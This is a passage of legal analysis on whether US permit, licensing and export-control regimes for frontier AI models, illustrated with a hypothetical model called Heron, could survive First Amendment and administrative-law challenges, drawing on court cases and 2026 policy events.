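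The Court requires fewer procedural safeguards when a permit doesn't depend on what people say. In 2002 it let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, because the city's rules set clear standards and applicants could go to court.

The *Freedman* safeguards would remove much of what supporters want from prior approval. If Heron counts as speech, the government would probably have to prove it dangerous, rather than Larkfield having to prove it safe. A regulator who relied only on Larkfield's own result of 2 in 100 could lose, but would have a much better case with the outside teams' 12 successes in 200 attempts.

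### Open weights

Publishing Heron's weights most resembles what Bernstein wanted to do, because Larkfield would be giving its work to everyone, including researchers who want to study it. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, argues that language models are pure speech because they model expressive activity. A rule restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, also calls the protection of code as speech a real barrier to controlling weights.

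The opposing view is that weights are closer to object code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher agree, since nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. Rozenshtein's argument seems better, because most people who download Heron will want to run it. But some researchers examine weights to learn how a model works, which is more like reading.

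The government might win even under strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach listed terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without having to show that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think a court would find this comparison more convincing for biological weapons than for loss of control, which may seem too abstract. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the law in *Holder* covered only help given to the listed groups or coordinated with them, whereas Larkfield would be publishing Heron for everyone.

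### A paid service

If Heron stays on Larkfield's computers, its users receive only its answers. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects these answers, partly because of the public's right to information and the right to editorial control. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive propaganda from abroad, so a user's right to read Heron's answers may not depend on whether Heron has rights.

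Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's output isn't really a message from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT can name a favourite Beatle whom neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI would choose. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the output as the speech of the person who uses the model, but not to treat the model as a speaker.

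Whether a permit for a paid service is lawful would also depend on what the regulator tests. If a court decides that the tests concern behaviour, the government needs only an important reason and a rule substantially related to it. This is easier to argue for a test of cyberattack ability, because the code does something when it runs. A test of whether Heron explains how to grow a virus examines the content of its answers, so strict scrutiny might apply. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals fail that standard, but its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, not safety permits.

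Refusing Heron altogether would block millions of harmless answers to prevent a few dangerous ones. The regulator would have an easier case if it instead required Larkfield to repair the filters or to limit answers about dangerous viruses to verified laboratories.

### A company licence

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that a licence can apply to a company's data centres, its training runs or its deployment of models. Rules about guarding the weights, monitoring test systems and screening staff least resemble censorship, because they concern how Larkfield runs its business. Mark and Scher cite a case from 2000 in which an appeal court upheld a requirement that a company selling automatic trading software register with the federal commodities regulator.

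The best argument against a company licence is that withdrawing it could silence the company entirely. A city can inspect a newspaper's printing works for fire hazards, but it can't decide whether the newspaper is responsible enough to publish. If Larkfield's licence depended on that kind of judgment, officials could withdraw it to punish the company for its opinions.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why courts might worry that officials could use a permit requirement to punish speech. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech by trying to cut it off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the judge found no credible threat behind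 the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, only retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. A developer claiming that officials refused it a licence in retaliation would have to prove their motive, which is hard when the law lets them refuse for vague reasons.

A company with a licence also has a legal interest in keeping it. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a hearing before the government takes it away. In an emergency, officials could probably act first and hold the hearing later, as they can when they seize diseased food.

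### Whether access to a model is an export

The US government had no permit law in June 2026, so it used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells an individual company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. This was the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

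Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The larger problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sees its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

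The government has two main replies. The first is that a foreign company could use a model's answers to train its own model, so access might eventually transfer the technology. But the same rules don't count giving a foreigner object code as a release of the source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The second is that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable and thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. The government would still have to explain why it banned every answer instead of only the dangerous ones. The best argument for a total ban, from Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials who fear a leak should stop the export first and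 settle the technical dispute afterwards.

Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The vote suggests many legislators doubted existing law was enough.

Even on the government's reading, export law is a poor substitute for a permit system. It doesn't directly let officials stop Larkfield from selling Heron to Americans. It also makes an exception for published software, so a model that anyone could download might be exempt, while the same model kept on a company's own computers would not be.

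### What an agency needs from Congress

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to regulate AI under an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher are certain that a permit system for AI would raise a major question, and they find no agency with the power to run one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher think that law is for securing supplies, not restricting releases.

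The Commerce Department could answer that judges usually give the government more leeway on national security. That might help it defend a temporary export order, but a permanent permit system for products that millions of Americans use would be much harder to justify that way.

Mark and Scher expect the slowness of government rule-making to be a bigger obstacle than free speech.

| Legal risk to an approval law | How serious Mark and Scher think it is | What they advise |
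|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority and slow rule-making | The largest obstacle | Congress should grant the power explicitly and exempt the agency from the usual White House review and public comment |
| The First Amendment | Courts will probably allow a permit system with safeguards | Clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government |
| Fair procedure for each company | Negligible | State when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, and let licences expire unless renewed |
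| Unequal treatment of one company | Highly unlikely to succeed in court | Keep evidence of why a developer was treated differently |

Under the ordinary procedure, the White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. That is up to 240 days, not counting drafting. The paperwork for collecting information from companies takes up to 208 days, followed by a separate 60-day review. OpenAI released three models between July and November 2026, so a test set through this procedure could be several models out of date.

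Exempting the agency from seeking public comment would save time but remove a chance to find mistakes. Courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, and outside experts often point out what the agency has missed. A 30-day comment period would keep most of this benefit.

Mark and Scher may also be too confident about the First Amendment. They think restricting dangerous models is in the public interest, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

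### No ruling yet on a model restriction

No court appears to have decided whether the US government can block an AI model or require a permit for it. A lawsuit over the June directive came closest to producing a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company, sued on 23 June because some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, had lost access to Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic didn't join the suit, and Legion dropped it once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

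Challenges to export controls on information often end this way. Bernstein never got a final ruling from the full appeals court. In a case about files for 3-D printed guns, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the government argued that the claims were moot because it no longer controlled the files' export. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) found that another challenger could not sue because the licensing rules no longer threatened him. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, far less than most lawsuits take, so a government could issue several such orders without having to defend one to a final judgment.

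Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such an order would in effect impose a permit requirement on one company, and OpenAI could argue that it was a prior restraint.

### A law that could survive

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. If courts decide that they are, they could strike down the whole law for lacking these protections, whereas including them unnecessarily would make the regulator somewhat slower and less flexible.

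Congress would first have to say explicitly that the agency may block a model, and whether that power covers paid services, open weights and internal use. A separate provision for each would help, because a court could then strike down the one for open weights and leave the others in force.

The grounds for refusal should be a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, with published tests for each. The FRONTIER Act's standard for auditors, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, would be risky for a permit. An official who disliked the opinions in a model's output could refuse the permit by rating the model's benefits low. A standard of "alignment" with American interests, the phrase Lutnick used about Fable 5, would be even riskier.

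The law also needs to set a deadline for the regulator to approve a model or ask a judge to block it. If Larkfield applied on 1 April to release Heron, the regulator could have until 1 May to act, and the judge could have until 15 May to rule. If Larkfield won, it could still launch Heron on 1 June. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to this process than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, which a judge might not review for weeks.

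The burden of proof is the hardest part to settle. Congress could require Larkfield to hand over all its test results and still make the government prove that Heron is dangerous. That would probably satisfy *Freedman*, but Larkfield could then release Heron whenever the evidence was inconclusive. Congress could instead split the burden, putting it on Larkfield for security and internal use, where free speech matters least, and on the government for publication.
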